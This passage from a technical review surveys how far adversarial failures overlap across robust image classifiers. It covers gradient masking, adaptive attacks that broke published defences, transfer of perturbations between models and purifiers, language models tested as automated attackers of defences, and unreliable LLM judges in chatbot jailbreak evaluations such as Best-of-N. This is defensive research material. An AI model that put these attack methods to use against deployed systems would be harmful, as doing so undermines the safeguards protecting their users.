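| All succeed | 3,319 | 33.2% |
| Contested | 4,210 | 42.1% |

The best of the 17 models had 63.92% robust accuracy under this attack, so it failed on 3,608 images. More than two-thirds of those images also defeated the other 16 models. At least one other model succeeded on the remaining 1,137, so the union rate is 75.3%, and the potential gain from combining models is about 11 points over the best single model.

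If the 17 models succeeded independently of one another and each were as accurate as the best one, all of them would succeed together on about five images. They actually do so on 3,319, even though most of them are less accurate than the best one.

In the journal version of the paper, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2023) report that all 21 models failed on 24.2% of images. If the attack stayed the same, adding four models reduced the number of such images by only about 50. The share may therefore have been close to levelling off, at least for the kinds of adversarially trained model then available.

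These counts come from a single attack, so they probably understate the all-fail set for those models. Schwinn and colleagues found that images are harder to attack when the model's loss doesn't change along the direction of the initial gradient. On such images, a search that follows the gradient can stall even though a damaging change exists. They proposed a loss function called Jitter to make attacks more effective. A better search might move some images from the all-robust and contested rows to lower rows.

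Lee and Chung provide a smaller comparison on test images, between two snapshots of the same network. They compared the best and last epochs of ResNet-18 models trained with PGD, using a 20-step attack. Averaged over ten seeds, 34.4% of the test images were robust at both epochs, 52.1% at neither, 10.2% only at the best and 3.3% only at the last. The two snapshots therefore disagree on 13.5% of the images, and those averages give a kappa of about 0.72. For TRADES, they disagree on 11.0%, with a kappa of about 0.78. Two supposedly different defences with a kappa near 0.75 would thus overlap about as much as two snapshots of one network from different stages of training.

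Without an attack, the final network correctly labelled more than 95% of the images it had lost between the two snapshots, but its accuracy on them fell almost to zero as the perturbation approached 8/255. Many contested images may be similar, with only a small difference in robustness separating a model that succeeds from one that fails.

### The limit set by the best model

No published count appears to cover the stronger models added to RobustBench since 2021. But the share of images that defeat every model can't exceed the best model's failure rate. The RobustBench leader has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so at most 26.29% of the test images, or 2,629, can defeat every model. Wu and colleagues' self-reported 74.97% would lower that limit to 25.03%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the leaderboard's top score of 62.12% gives a limit of 37.88%, and Wang and colleagues' 71.0% gives 29.0%. Each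 limit would rise if a better attack lowered the model's robust accuracy.

All 17 models in the 2021 pool failed on the same 24.7% of images, already slightly less than the share on which the 2024 leader fails. The comparison favours the older models because they faced one attack instead of four, and because the pool gets credit if any model withstands the attack, without anyone having to choose the right model for each image.

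It is unknown how many of the 2,471 shared failures would remain if the leader joined the old pool of 17 models. The leader is robustly correct on about 980 more images than the best of the 17. Those gains could come largely from the 1,137 images that some weaker model already classified correctly under attack, which would leave most of the shared failures in place, or they could come from the shared failures themselves. The two published accuracies are compatible with either, so only a new image-by-image count could distinguish them. Even that count wouldn't show how many of the remaining failures a better model could fix, since some perturbed pictures may no longer show their original class to a person.

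### Failures by class

Robust accuracy differs widely between classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls a class "robust" if its robust accuracy is above the model's overall figure and "vulnerable" if it is below. It applies these definitions to models trained on six image datasets, and groups CIFAR-10's ten classes into transportation and animals.

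Croce and colleagues compared the classes across RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models. Classes with high accuracy on untouched images generally had high robust accuracy too. Deer were an exception, since their robust accuracy dropped sharply under the maximum-norm budget but not under the Euclidean one. Croce and colleagues suggest the features of this class may be especially sensitive to maximum-norm changes. If so, the mix of classes in an all-fail set depends on the type of budget as well as its size.

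They also found that accuracy became more even across classes as overall robust accuracy rose, measuring evenness by the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies divided by their average. That ratio can fall even when the gaps stay the same. For example, a standard deviation of 15 points gives 0.33 at an average of 45% and 0.21 at 70%. The trend alone doesn't show that the weakest classes are catching up in percentage points. MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images, produced larger differences between classes than other methods with similar robust accuracy (around 57%).

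*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) identifies cats as the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 class under adversarial perturbation. A different class, apparently dogs, was worst for most natural corruptions, such as frost or pixelation, so the class that is hardest under attack is not always the hardest under other disturbances. The network tested had 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 59.5% on adversarial ones, which looks more like an undefended network facing a mild attack than a defended one. Its ranking of the classes may therefore not hold for the models on RobustBench.

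The wrong labels are concentrated too. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks that can succeed with any wrong label push images towards only a limited number of the other classes. Two models that fail on the same image may therefore often give it the same wrong label, although the finding doesn't establish how often.

Differences between classes can explain only a small part of the shared failures. If difficulty depended only on class, and every model failed on 80% of the images in the hardest class, then 17 otherwise independent models would all fail on 0.8¹⁷, or 2.3%, of that class and on a smaller share of every other class. In the 2021 count, all 17 models failed on the same 24.7% of the test set. Most of that overlap must come from some images being much harder than others in the same class, or from similarities between the models.

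## Defences that looked complementary until they were attacked properly

The counts in the last section covered adversarially trained models, on which the standard attacks work fairly well. On other kinds of defence, the same attacks can miss most of the damaging changes. Every miss looks like a success for the defence, and enough of these false successes can make two defences look complementary.

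Suppose defence A really is robust on 700 of 1,000 images and defence B is robust on none, but the attack on B fails at random on half of them. The results would be:

| | B appears robust | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A robust** | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| **A not robust** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The measured union rate is 85%, and B seems to protect 150 images that A doesn't. A proper attack breaks B on all 1,000 images, and the union rate falls to 70%, which is A's rate alone. Error consistency doesn't reveal the problem here. Kappa is 0 in the table, as it would be for two unrelated defences, and it is still 0 after the proper attack because B then fails on every image.

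Adding more defences like B makes the problem worse. With five of them, and attacks that fail independently, the all-fail set would appear to shrink from 300 images to about nine, although only A has any robustness. The distortion is smaller if the attacks fail on the same images for every defence, or mostly on images that A already classifies correctly under attack.

### Scoring each image by its most successful attack

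Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommend combining attacks image by image. Let r_ia be 1 if the model still labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a} r_{ia}\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ia}.$$

The left side is the recommended score, which counts an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. AutoAttack already applies this per-image rule to its own four attacks. The right side is the accuracy under the single attack that lowers it most. This accuracy can be too high, because another attack may break images that this one missed.

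Here is an invented example with 100 images:

| Defence | Correct after attack X | Correct after attack Y | Under the best single attack | Correct after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| B | 52 | 70 | 52 | 40 |

A does better against X and B does better against Y, but an attacker can use both attacks, and A then withstands them on ten more images than B. A researcher who tested A only with X and B only with Y would report 60 for A and 70 for B, and wrongly rank B higher. Carlini and colleagues consider such comparisons useless, especially when one attack is much weaker than the other. They add that even the image-by-image rule can only rank defences tested under the same threat model.

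They also note that the best single attack often comes close to the combined result. The rule helps most when the attacks are really different. If every attack in the set fails for the same reason, combining them leaves the false successes in place.

### Signs of a failed attack

The usual reason is gradient masking. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, and some defences make that gradient useless without removing the damaging changes it would have led to. Carlini and colleagues list several results that should make a reader suspicious:

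- Accuracy goes up when the attacker gets a larger budget. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.
- Accuracy stays above guessing when each colour value may move by half its range. The attacker can then turn every picture into the same grey square.
- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
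- Doubling the number of steps breaks more images, which means the original search stopped too early.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs, or one that adds random noise, breaks images that a gradient-based attack could not.

The last sign is especially useful for counting overlap. It can be checked on each image, so it identifies particular false successes as well as casting doubt on the attack. The absence of all five signs does not prove robustness, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist.

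### Defences that failed a second test

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defences from the main machine-learning conferences. They chose them to illustrate different ideas and left out any that seemed likely to fail in the same way as another. One defence kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, another used error-correcting codes, and two combined several networks. Someone looking for complementary defences in 2020 might have picked a similar set.

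All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked were substantially less robust than claimed, and most gave no more protection than a baseline model. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, but they often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without properly adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. A fixed test is therefore likely to miss different weaknesses in different defences, which can make the defences look complementary.

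A more recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It gives the classifier noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the RobustBench record, without any adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the released code, which gives somewhat lower figures than the larger models in the original paper, and attacked it at 8/255:

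| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| First adaptive attack | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Second adaptive attack | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both adaptive attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

*Accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.*

The combined attack is slightly stronger than either attack alone, but the difference is well within the run-to-run variation of about two points. The drop from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9% is far too large to be noise. If this defence and the RobustBench leader succeeded independently, the 61.8% figure would imply that at least one of them would succeed on 90.0% of inputs, about 16 points more than the leader alone. The 10.9% figure would imply 76.6%, about three points more than the leader alone.

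An existing test would have exposed the problem earlier. It modifies the model so that every image certainly has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack can find one. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that when images were altered to fool their model, the alterations looked like the target class to people, which is common in robust models. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can have this property with almost no robustness.

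Mistakes in an attack can also hide real complementarity, by making a defence appear to fail on inputs where it succeeds. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was. In the corrected version, they save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

When a defence uses random noise, as this one does, the same altered picture may fool the model on one run and not on the next, so some successes in a single run will be due to chance. Averaging over ten runs gives a reliable accuracy, but it does not by itself determine which images belong in the all-fail set.

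### Defences attacked by language models

Careful re-evaluation takes experts a long time, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do it. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. Each language model received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within the budget. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its unattacked level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, defeating 11 of the 51 defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated only six of the 51, but 18 of the 24 exercises.

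Accuracy on the same defence varied enormously with the attacker:

| Defence | No attack | After the weakest attack | After the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE, which filters the input | 99.8% | 98.9% | 3.1% |
| k-Winners Take All | 85.0% | 58.4% | 2.0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 89.0% | 62.9% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

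*Only attempts that produced a usable result count. The last defence had just one.*

SABRE looks almost perfect or almost worthless, depending on which language model attacked it. "Ensemble everything everywhere" keeps 83.7% accuracy under attack here, compared with about 11% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The error-correcting codes keep 62.9%, although Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented that defence five years earlier. The result for TRADES is much more accurate, since the strongest attack left 57.2% and RobustBench lists a TRADES model at 53.08%.

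None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks. A researcher who took these scores at face value might conclude that the older defences were unusually strong. *AutoAdvExBench* warns against treating even a successful attack as a definitive break, because some of the implementations may be simplified or badly tuned. A failed attack is even weaker evidence about a defence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their success rates are also out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

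### How much attack collections still differ

The choice among strong attacks now makes little difference for adversarially trained models at the standard maximum-norm budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with new collections of attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. The new attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives results for every budget. The paper again applies the per-image rule, keeping the smallest change that any attack in the collection found for each image.

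Under the maximum-norm budget, robust accuracy against the largest new collection of attacks was within 0.9 percentage points of robust accuracy against AutoAttack for all 30 models. The gaps were larger under the Euclidean budget, where one ImageNet model had 20.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new collection. Like all the ImageNet models in the comparison, that model had been trained for the maximum-norm budget.

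These averages set a minimum for how many images the two methods disagree on. In the Euclidean case, the new collection must have broken at least 48 images that AutoAttack missed. In the largest maximum-norm case, AutoAttack must have broken at least nine that the new collection missed. The true numbers could be higher if each method broke some images that the other didn't. Even so, several dozen images in 1,000 would be few compared with the 42% that were contested among the 17 models in the 2021 count, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain most of that disagreement.

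Scionis and colleagues also use an index from *AttackBench* to measure how close a collection of attacks comes to the best result from their whole pool. A score of 100% means that the collection finds a change as small as the pool's best on every image. On 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks, their largest collection averaged 99.57% under the maximum norm. However, the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it cannot fairly test defences that hide their gradients. Many of the defences most likely to produce false successes are of this kind.

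The same experiments also measure real complementarity. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the model that needs the largest change before it fails. The pool's union rate at a given budget is the share of images on which that change exceeds the budget. Under the maximum norm, the smallest successful change against the best CIFAR-10 model was on average 87.7% as large as against the best of the 20 models for each image. For the ten ImageNet models the figure was 83.9%. The potential gain from picking the best model for each image is therefore moderate, and probably a little smaller than these figures imply. An attack can overestimate the change needed but never underestimate it, and picking the largest of 20 estimates favours the overestimates.

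### When a language model judges the attack

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong. With chatbots, the attacker usually wants an answer that the model should refuse, and somebody has to decide whether the reply is really harmful. Researchers often leave this decision to a second language model, called a judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well automated judges identify harmful replies, using 100 harmful requests, four chatbots and five attack methods. People rated 6,642 of the replies that one judge had considered harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges often did little better than guessing. For replies to unmodified requests, one of them was right on 45% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

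People rated only the chatbot replies that the first judge had flagged, so these results leave out most plain refusals and other easy cases. They also don't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But flagged replies are the ones researchers report as successful attacks, so errors among them matter a great deal.

Researchers commonly count a request as a failure for the chatbot if the judge flags even one reply. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms over 10,000 replies, so a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on nearly every request. If the same happened to every chatbot in a pool, all of those requests would wrongly land in the all-fail set. Harmful replies that a judge misses instead create false successes, as weak attacks on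 image classifiers do, and can make chatbots look complementary.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. After this correction, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison. The correction improves the average but can't show which requests produced harmful replies. If a judge flags 80 replies and only a quarter of its flags are right, the best estimate is 20 real failures, which could be any of the 80.

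Collecting several flagged replies for each request makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful. If each flag has a 20% chance of being right and the errors are independent, ten flags give an 89% chance. But the judges' errors depend on the request. Their accuracy varied widely between requests, and averaged only 70% even on the 41 they handled best. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so adding more judges can't replace having people check the replies.

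## Whether difficulty and successful attacks carry over between models

The attacker targets each model separately, so two defended classifiers can both fail on the same photograph of a deer even if each needs a different perturbation. The photograph still belongs in their all-fail set. A single perturbation that fools both models is enough to prove that they both fail on an image, but it isn't required, so low transfer between two defences is weak evidence that they protect different images.

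### Ranking images by difficulty

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked whether different networks find the same images hard. They attack each training image in every epoch, record the loss, and average it over the whole training run. An image's difficulty score is then its place in the ranking:

$$d(x)=\text{share of images whose average loss is higher than that of }x,$$

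with ties counting half. The hardest images score close to 0 and the easiest close to 1. To compare two training runs, they take the average absolute difference between an image's two scores. If the rankings were unrelated, this distance would be about 0.33, although Liu and colleagues give 0.375.

A ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet, both trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, ranked the images by difficulty in similar orders. An image's position differed between the two rankings by an average of 3.0% of the ranking's length, compared with 1.6% to 1.9% between two runs of the same network with different random seeds.

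This distance can be read as a rate of disagreement. If every image harder than a cutoff counts as a failure, and the cutoff is at the same position in both rankings, the distance equals the share of images that fail in only one ranking, averaged over all cutoffs. At a distance of 0.030, two equally accurate models would typically disagree on about 3% of images. Lee and Chung's two snapshots of a single ResNet-18 disagreed on 13.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from averaging the loss over a whole training run, which smooths out the small differences that decide whether a finished model withstands an attack.

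The architecture figures may also describe unattacked images. In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 repeatedly and found a distance between runs of 0.0189 on clean images and 0.0857 under PGD. Their architecture comparison supposedly used PGD, but its figure for repeated ResNet-18 runs is 0.0189, which matches the clean result. If it did use clean images, the difference between architectures under attack is probably larger than 0.030. Even under PGD, the distance between runs is only about a quarter of the distance between unrelated rankings, so retraining preserves most of the ordering.

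The type of disturbance has a much larger effect. The ranking under PGD differed from the ranking on clean images by 0.171, about half the distance expected by chance. On test images, the PGD ranking differed from the altered-contrast ranking by 0.308 and from the Gaussian-blur ranking by 0.296. Both distances are closer to chance, so difficulty under attack is almost unrelated to difficulty under those two corruptions.

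One variant of adversarial training gives each training image its own attacker's budget, raising it when the network withstands a larger one and lowering it when the network fails. The final budgets had a correlation of 0.844 with the images' difficulty scores. For most images with high loss, the network can tolerate only small changes.

Liu and colleagues also show the easiest and hardest images of each class. The easy ones look much alike, while the hard ones vary widely, and some are ambiguous or have the wrong label. Wrong labels can produce shared failures even without an attack. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", every model that correctly recognises the cat will be marked wrong. The examples don't show how common such images are.

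A network also learns little from hard images alone. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on only the 10,000 hardest images, and its robust test accuracy never rose much above the 10% expected from random guessing, whichever optimiser they used. Adding harder images to the easy ones improved robustness if they stopped training early enough.

### Images that are easy to attack on several networks

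Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured difficulty by the smallest perturbation that changes a model's label. An image is "attackable" for a model if that perturbation is below a strict threshold, and "robust" if it is above a much more generous one. In their experiments the thresholds were 0.05 and 0.39, and images in between counted as neither. An image is universally attackable for a set of models if it is attackable for every one of them:

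$$A^{(\mathcal M)}_n=\bigcap_{k\in\mathcal M}A_{n,k}.$$

Here A with subscripts n and k means that image n is attackable for model k. The perturbation can differ between models, so the definition concerns shared difficulty, not transfer. It also doesn't depend on whether the model's original label was right, so a confidently wrong prediction can count as robust, though not as robustly correct.

Raina and Gales then tried to predict which images are universally attackable. They trained a small detector on the internal signals of each of three networks with different designs (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet). To score a new image, they averaged the three detectors' probabilities and raised the result to a power of at least 1, because the set of universally attackable images can only shrink as models are added. They tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, with a Wide ResNet that the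 detectors had no access to. They trained the detectors using a one-step attack but used PGD in some tests.

The detectors identified attackable and robust images better than the networks' own confidence did, so some of what makes an image easy to attack must be common to several designs. But all four networks were undefended, and an undefended network fails on nearly every image at the usual perturbation budgets. The experiment therefore concerns how small a perturbation can be and still succeed, rather than which images survive a perturbation of fixed size. Adversarial training may change how the images rank in difficulty.

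### When a model's scores reveal its fragile images

Running a defended model once on each image is often enough to rank the images by fragility. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compares two quantities for each image. The input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and estimating it takes a long search. The logit margin is the gap between the model's two highest class scores, and computing it takes only a single run.

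They call a model margin-consistent if its input margins and logit margins put all images in the same order. They prove that the logit margin can replace the search if and only if the model is margin-consistent. In such a model, every budget has a cut-off on the logit margin that perfectly separates the fragile images from the robust ones. If the two margins order a pair of images differently, a budget between their input margins makes one image fragile and the other robust, and no cut-off on the logit margin can separate them correctly.

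Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so a value of 0.75 means that 87.5% of image pairs are in the same order. They estimated input margins with the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images for 32 adversarially trained CIFAR models, most of them from RobustBench. For 30 of the models the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85. A cut-off that caught 95% of the images fragile at 8/255 also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones.

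The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same test flagged more than 80% of their robust images. One had 63.89% robust accuracy, so it was not a poor defence even though its scores failed to reveal fragile images. Both came from training methods that try to enlarge the input margin directly, but two models are too few to establish that as the cause. The networks still contained the information internally, since a small extra network, given their internal signals and a few thousand images with known margins, raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

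Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the property holds when a network's internal representation roughly preserves distances near the boundary between classes, up to a constant factor. A picture far from the boundary in pixel space is then also far from it in the final layer.

A model can predict the wrong label with a large logit margin. Each margin also describes only one model. Comparing how several margin-consistent models rank the same images by logit margin would give a quick estimate of how far their fragile images overlap, but direct attacks would still be needed to tell which images near the cut-off are fragile.

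### Perturbations that carry over between adversarially trained models

Shared failure and transfer differ most for undefended networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with PGD at 4/255 and fooled it on all 500 ImageNet-style pictures. The altered pictures fooled three other undefended networks only 2.8% of the time on average. Attacking those networks directly would normally fool them on almost every picture too, so nearly all the pictures would be shared failures even though hardly any perturbations transferred.

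Transfer rates depend on the attack as well as on the models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can deliberately choose perturbations that don't transfer. Its attack, designed to fool one network without affecting retrained copies of it, produced the intended wrong label 98.1% of the time at 16/255. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the right label on 85.7% of the pictures, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

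Wang and colleagues next tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. They kept only images that all the models classified correctly before the attack, and created each perturbation using one model, without access to the others.

| Perturbation made on | ResNet-50 fails | ConvNeXt-B fails | ViT-B fails | Swin-B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2%** | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
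| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | **14.2%** | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | **42.0%** | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | **32.4%** |

*PGD at 4/255. Bold figures are direct attacks.*

The average transfer rate is 5.8%, which is low partly because these models are hard to fool even directly. A transferred perturbation succeeds between 10% and 32% as often as a direct attack on the same target. Architecture alone doesn't explain how often perturbations transfer. Perturbations made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of pictures, while perturbations made on the adversarially trained model fooled the undefended one on 5.6%.

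Wang and colleagues tested whether the defended models have similar weak points. They used the gradient to mark each colour value in a picture as sensitive in one direction, sensitive in the other, or insensitive. The maps from different undefended networks had almost nothing in common, but those from defended networks were consistently similar, with the sensitive areas tending to lie on the object in the picture.

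The table doesn't show how many pictures Swin-B and ViT-B both fail on. Swin-B fails on 32.4% and ViT-B on 42.0%, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 32.4% of the pictures. The transfer rate of 13.6% doesn't narrow this range, because a perturbation made on Swin-B can fool ViT-B without fooling Swin-B. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, produced such perturbations on ConvNeXt-B. They fooled ConvNeXt-B on 4.4% of pictures, but ResNet-50 on 8.8% and ViT-B on 9.6%, so at most half of the perturbations that fooled each of the other two models can also have fooled ConvNeXt-B.

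The average PGD transfer rate between the four models rises to 37.2% at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues distrust results at that budget because such a large change may just damage the image. They prefer to judge transfer at 4/255, or by whether the attack can make a model predict a specific wrong label.

Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation for the effect of budget. They distinguish two kinds of perturbation. One changes features that are useful for prediction but too faint for people to rely on, and the other exploits a quirk of one trained network. Copies of the network trained with other random seeds should respond to the first kind but not the second. So they show the original and altered pictures to four copies and measure how far the copies' averaged predictions move. They divide the result by the typical difference between real pictures of the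 two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had changed class, and a value near 0 means they hardly respond.

For undefended CIFAR-10 networks, many successful small perturbations affected only the network under attack, while larger ones mostly affected retrained copies of it too. Adversarial training protected against the quirks of individual networks at small budgets. Perturbations had to reach about 32/255, far beyond the usual 8/255, before they substantially changed the useful features. This fits the low transfer rates at small budgets, although the comparison is between retrained copies of one network, not different defences.

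### Purifiers

Attacks transfer far better between purifiers. Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, including the one from *Divide and Conquer* (listed below as DCDefense), each in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. They generated every perturbation using a ninth, a diffusion purifier (DDIM) shortened to three denoising steps, and averaged the gradient over five random runs.

| Purifier | Wrong before any attack | PGD on the classifier alone, 4/255 | Transferred, 4/255 | Transferred, 8/255 |
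|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 99.6% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 97.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 97.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 98.2% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

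*Share of pictures that the classifier mislabels after purification. The last five purifiers use diffusion models.*

The transferred attack succeeds on 79.5% of pictures on average at the smaller budget, although most of these defences look strong against an attack that ignores the purifier. (The published average of 80.4% includes the classifier without a purifier.) A few of the transferred attack's successes are pictures that the purifier causes the classifier to get wrong even without an attack.

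Here the transfer rates do set a useful minimum for the share of pictures that defeat every purifier. Each purifier receives the same altered pictures, and at 8/255 the eight failure rates fall short of 100% by a total of 10.6 points. Even if each purifier withstood the attack on different pictures, at least 89.4% of the pictures would defeat all eight, with a single perturbation per picture. At 4/255 the purifiers withstand too many attacks to guarantee that any picture defeats all eight, but DiffPure and ContrastDiff must both fail on at least 21.6% of the pictures. Most of these purifiers use random noise, so another run could change the exact figures.

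The common classifier may account for some of this. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. Perturbations made on the mean filter succeeded on only 7.4% of pictures with DiffPure and 8.8% with ContrastDiff, even with the same classifier. A perturbation evidently has to survive a strong purifier before it can fool the classifier. But these results don't show how often perturbations would transfer if each purifier protected a different classifier. The 79.5% is therefore best read as the overlap among purifiers that protect the same classifier, which has no defence of its own.

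Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, changing only the network that processes the picture. Two robust versions of that network, FARE and SimCLIP, were trained adversarially without labels. Perturbations made on FARE caused wrong answers with SimCLIP on 11.6% of questions, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack on SimCLIP. With TeCoA, another robust version, perturbations made on FARE caused wrong answers on 7.0% of questions, compared with 13.8% for a direct attack. Perturbations made on the undefended version caused wrong answers on at most 0.6% of questions with any of the three robust versions.

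These experiments all stay within one family of defences. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out transfer between adversarially trained models and purifiers, so their results don't show whether a pool of both would share fewer perturbations.

### Whether robust models become alike

If adversarial training led every network to the same solution, the networks' successes and failures would overlap extensively. Jones and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2022, after finding that robust ImageNet networks had very similar internal representations. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the idea on more datasets and with four similarity measures instead of one. They compared networks trained with the same limit on the Euclidean size of perturbations, using limits from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

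Klabunde and colleagues found that on the full ImageNet, networks' representations became more alike as robustness increased, by every measure they used. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the measure based on whether the same pictures are nearest neighbours in different networks rose significantly with robustness; the other three did not. The networks' predictions on ordinary pictures agreed less as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the predictions closer together.

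Part of the fall in agreement is expected, because more robust networks are usually less accurate and raw agreement does not correct for accuracy. But Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement was also well below the maximum that the networks' accuracies allowed.

They found more convergence when they tested which features the networks respond to. They altered a picture of one class until one network represented it almost like a picture of another class, then gave the result to a second network. The more robust the two networks were, the more similar their predictions on these altered pictures. This agrees with the higher relative transfer between defended classifiers, but it doesn't measure shared failures, because the experiments used ordinary and reconstructed pictures rather than attacks within a perturbation budget. Robust networks can therefore depend on similar features and still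 place the boundaries between classes differently.

### Models with deliberately separate weak points

Wang and colleagues recommend designing future defences to differ in their vulnerabilities as well as to be individually robust, for example by training models to have dissimilar gradients. This could protect a hidden model from an attacker who has access only to a public one, but not necessarily from an attacker who has access to both.

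If one classifier uses only the left half of a picture and another uses only the right half, a perturbation made on one never affects the other, so transfer between them is zero. But a maximum-norm budget limits each colour value separately, so the attacker can change both halves at once and fool both classifiers with one picture. A Euclidean budget limits the combined length of the two changes. If they are equally long, the combined change is √2 times as long as either, so with a cap of 0.5 each half can use only about 0.35. Having separate weak points then protects a picture from a single perturbation that fools both classifiers only if fooling them takes larger changes than this.

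The separation doesn't reduce the all-fail set, because both classifiers fail on a picture whenever each has a damaging perturbation within the budget, even if the two perturbations differ. To raise the union rate, training has to make at least one model robust on pictures that defeat the others, and dissimilar gradients don't guarantee that.

One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined several networks trained to make diverse predictions, so that a perturbation made to fool one network would be less likely to fool the others.

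## Voting, selecting and certifying: how much of the combined success can be used

A pool of models needs a rule for combining its predictions into one answer, and the union rate doesn't account for that rule. The ten constant classifiers described earlier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, have a union rate of 100%. But picking the classifier whose fixed answer is right for an attacked picture is the same task as classifying the picture. A program that picks is itself a classifier, and an attacker can target it too.

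The difference is in who moves first. Write f_j(x) for the label that model j gives to x. An image counts towards the union rate if

$$\text{there is a model } j \text{ such that } f_j(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta .$$

A perfect selector, which sees the altered picture and always finds a correct model if there is one, would succeed if

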